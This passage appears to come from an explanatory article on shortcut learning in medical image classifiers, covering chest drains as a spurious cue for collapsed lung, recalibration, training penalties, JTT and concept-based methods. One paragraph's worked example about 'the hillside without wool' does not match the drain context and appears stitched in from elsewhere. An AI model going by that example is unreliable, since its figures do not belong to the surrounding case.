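In their experiments, Kina and Petersen fitted a correction curve for each group on validation images rather than applying this formula directly. They used weights that made diseased and healthy patients count equally. This correction raised the AUC on misaligned cases from 0.23 to 0.73 but lowered the AUC on aligned cases from 0.995 to 0.73.

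Both changes come from lowering the scores of patients with drains relative to the others. This makes the aligned test harder, because it compares diseased patients with drains to healthy patients without them. It makes the misaligned test easier, because that test compares diseased patients without drains to healthy patients with them. It does little to improve the ranking of patients within either the drain or no-drain group. The fall to 0.73 mostly reflects the loss of an advantage that came from the drain, but a hospital where drains and disease are still linked in the old way would see a real loss of performance.

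The correction may also go too far. With MedSigLIP, a pretrained medical model whose features stayed fixed, it raised the AUC on misaligned cases from 0.568 to 0.874 but lowered the AUC on aligned cases from 0.893 to 0.757. If drains no longer affected the scores, the two corrected AUCs should be similar, unless the misaligned cases were easier to read. The corrected model may have treated a drain as evidence against a collapsed lung.

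The 100 test images included only 25 for each combination of disease and drain, so an AUC of 0.73 has a margin of error of about ±0.14. The classifier that supplied the drain labels had an AUC of only 0.84 on 60 test images. On a second dataset, SIIM-ACR, with drain labels from another research group, recalibration again gave the best balance between aligned and misaligned cases. It also beat a method that trains the model to focus on marked regions.

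Anyone using the recalibrated model must also know whether each patient has a drain, and getting this wrong can do more harm than leaving the score alone. For example, if software misclassified the hillside without wool as another kind of place, it would convert the score of 0.69 from a prevalence of 0.1 instead of 0.9, giving 0.95 instead of 0.20.

Kina and Petersen also tested a version that avoids this problem. During training, it penalizes any difference in average score between patients with and without drains, measured separately for diseased and healthy patients. It needs drain labels for training but not when a doctor uses the model. With MedImageInsight, another fixed pretrained model, its AUCs were 0.773 on aligned cases and 0.890 on misaligned ones, a slightly better balance than recalibration with the same model.

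### Whether the fault lies in the features or the last step

Kina and Petersen conclude that the main problem is in the final step, since recalibration helped without changing the network's features. The benchmark by Müller and Berens gives some support to this view. After rebalancing, a classifier could still recover the patient's sex from the network's disease features 67% of the time. But when the link between sex and disease was reversed, the network did about as well as networks from which sex was almost impossible to recover, so it had largely stopped using the information about sex that it still encoded.

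However, the spurious correlation can also damage the features. In the same benchmark, a simple classifier could identify fluid around the lungs from the disease features 68% of the time after standard training, 76% after rebalancing and 80% with the best separation methods. The features consisted of only two numbers, which may have left too little room for information about both disease and sex. In a more extreme case, Shah and colleagues' networks had learned nothing useful from the photographs below the digits, so changing the last step could not have helped.

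Whether changing the last step is enough therefore depends on how the network learned its features. A fixed pretrained model's features stay the same when a developer adds new labels, so a new misleading link can affect only the part trained on those labels. Before any correction, the two pretrained models in Kina and Petersen's study had AUCs of about 0.57 and 0.64 on misaligned cases, compared with 0.23 for the network trained entirely on the linked data. Changing the last step is a sensible first choice for fixed pretrained models. For a network trained entirely on linked data, a developer can retrain the final layer on balanced images and compare the result with a network trained entirely on balanced images. If the fully balanced network does much better on misaligned cases, the features need work too.

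### When the cue is unknown

JTT is the main option here that doesn't require anyone to name the cue, but it depends on the first network's errors being mostly cases where the cue and the disease don't match. Developers can also group a model's errors and ask a radiologist what the images in each group have in common, as in the drain audit, then apply one of the other remedies to the cue the radiologist identifies.

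Some models make it easier to find the spurious features they rely on. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) describes a model that classifies tissue slides using a list of visual concepts people can inspect. A pathologist judged that 75% of the concepts learned from one dataset and 86% of those from another each captured a single feature of the tissue. The researchers excluded the concepts that looked spurious and retrained the model, which still performed well. This suggests that excluding them did little harm to accuracy, but measuring the benefit would require a test on slides where the excluded concepts were misleading.

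In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire use a sparse autoencoder to break a network's internal values into separate concepts, and an automated procedure to identify the spurious ones. Training then penalises the network if changing one of these concepts would change its answer. They report "ceiling worst-group accuracy" on CheXpert images in which a cue and the label were linked.

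Such a method could help when a dataset has no misaligned cases to rebalance or reweight, as in the early COVID-19 collections. But the automated procedure can misclassify a concept and suppress a real sign of disease. Fel and colleagues also found that training against a concept can change how the network represents it, so the original detector may no longer find it even though the information is still there.

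A developer may also know the source of the unwanted variation without knowing exactly what it looks like. The researchers who fine-tuned tissue-slide models on the same tissue under different stains and scanners didn't have to specify which colours or textures the models should ignore. This method requires images of the same tissue under different conditions. Rescanning a slide is easy, but X-raying a patient again on a second machine exposes them to more radiation.
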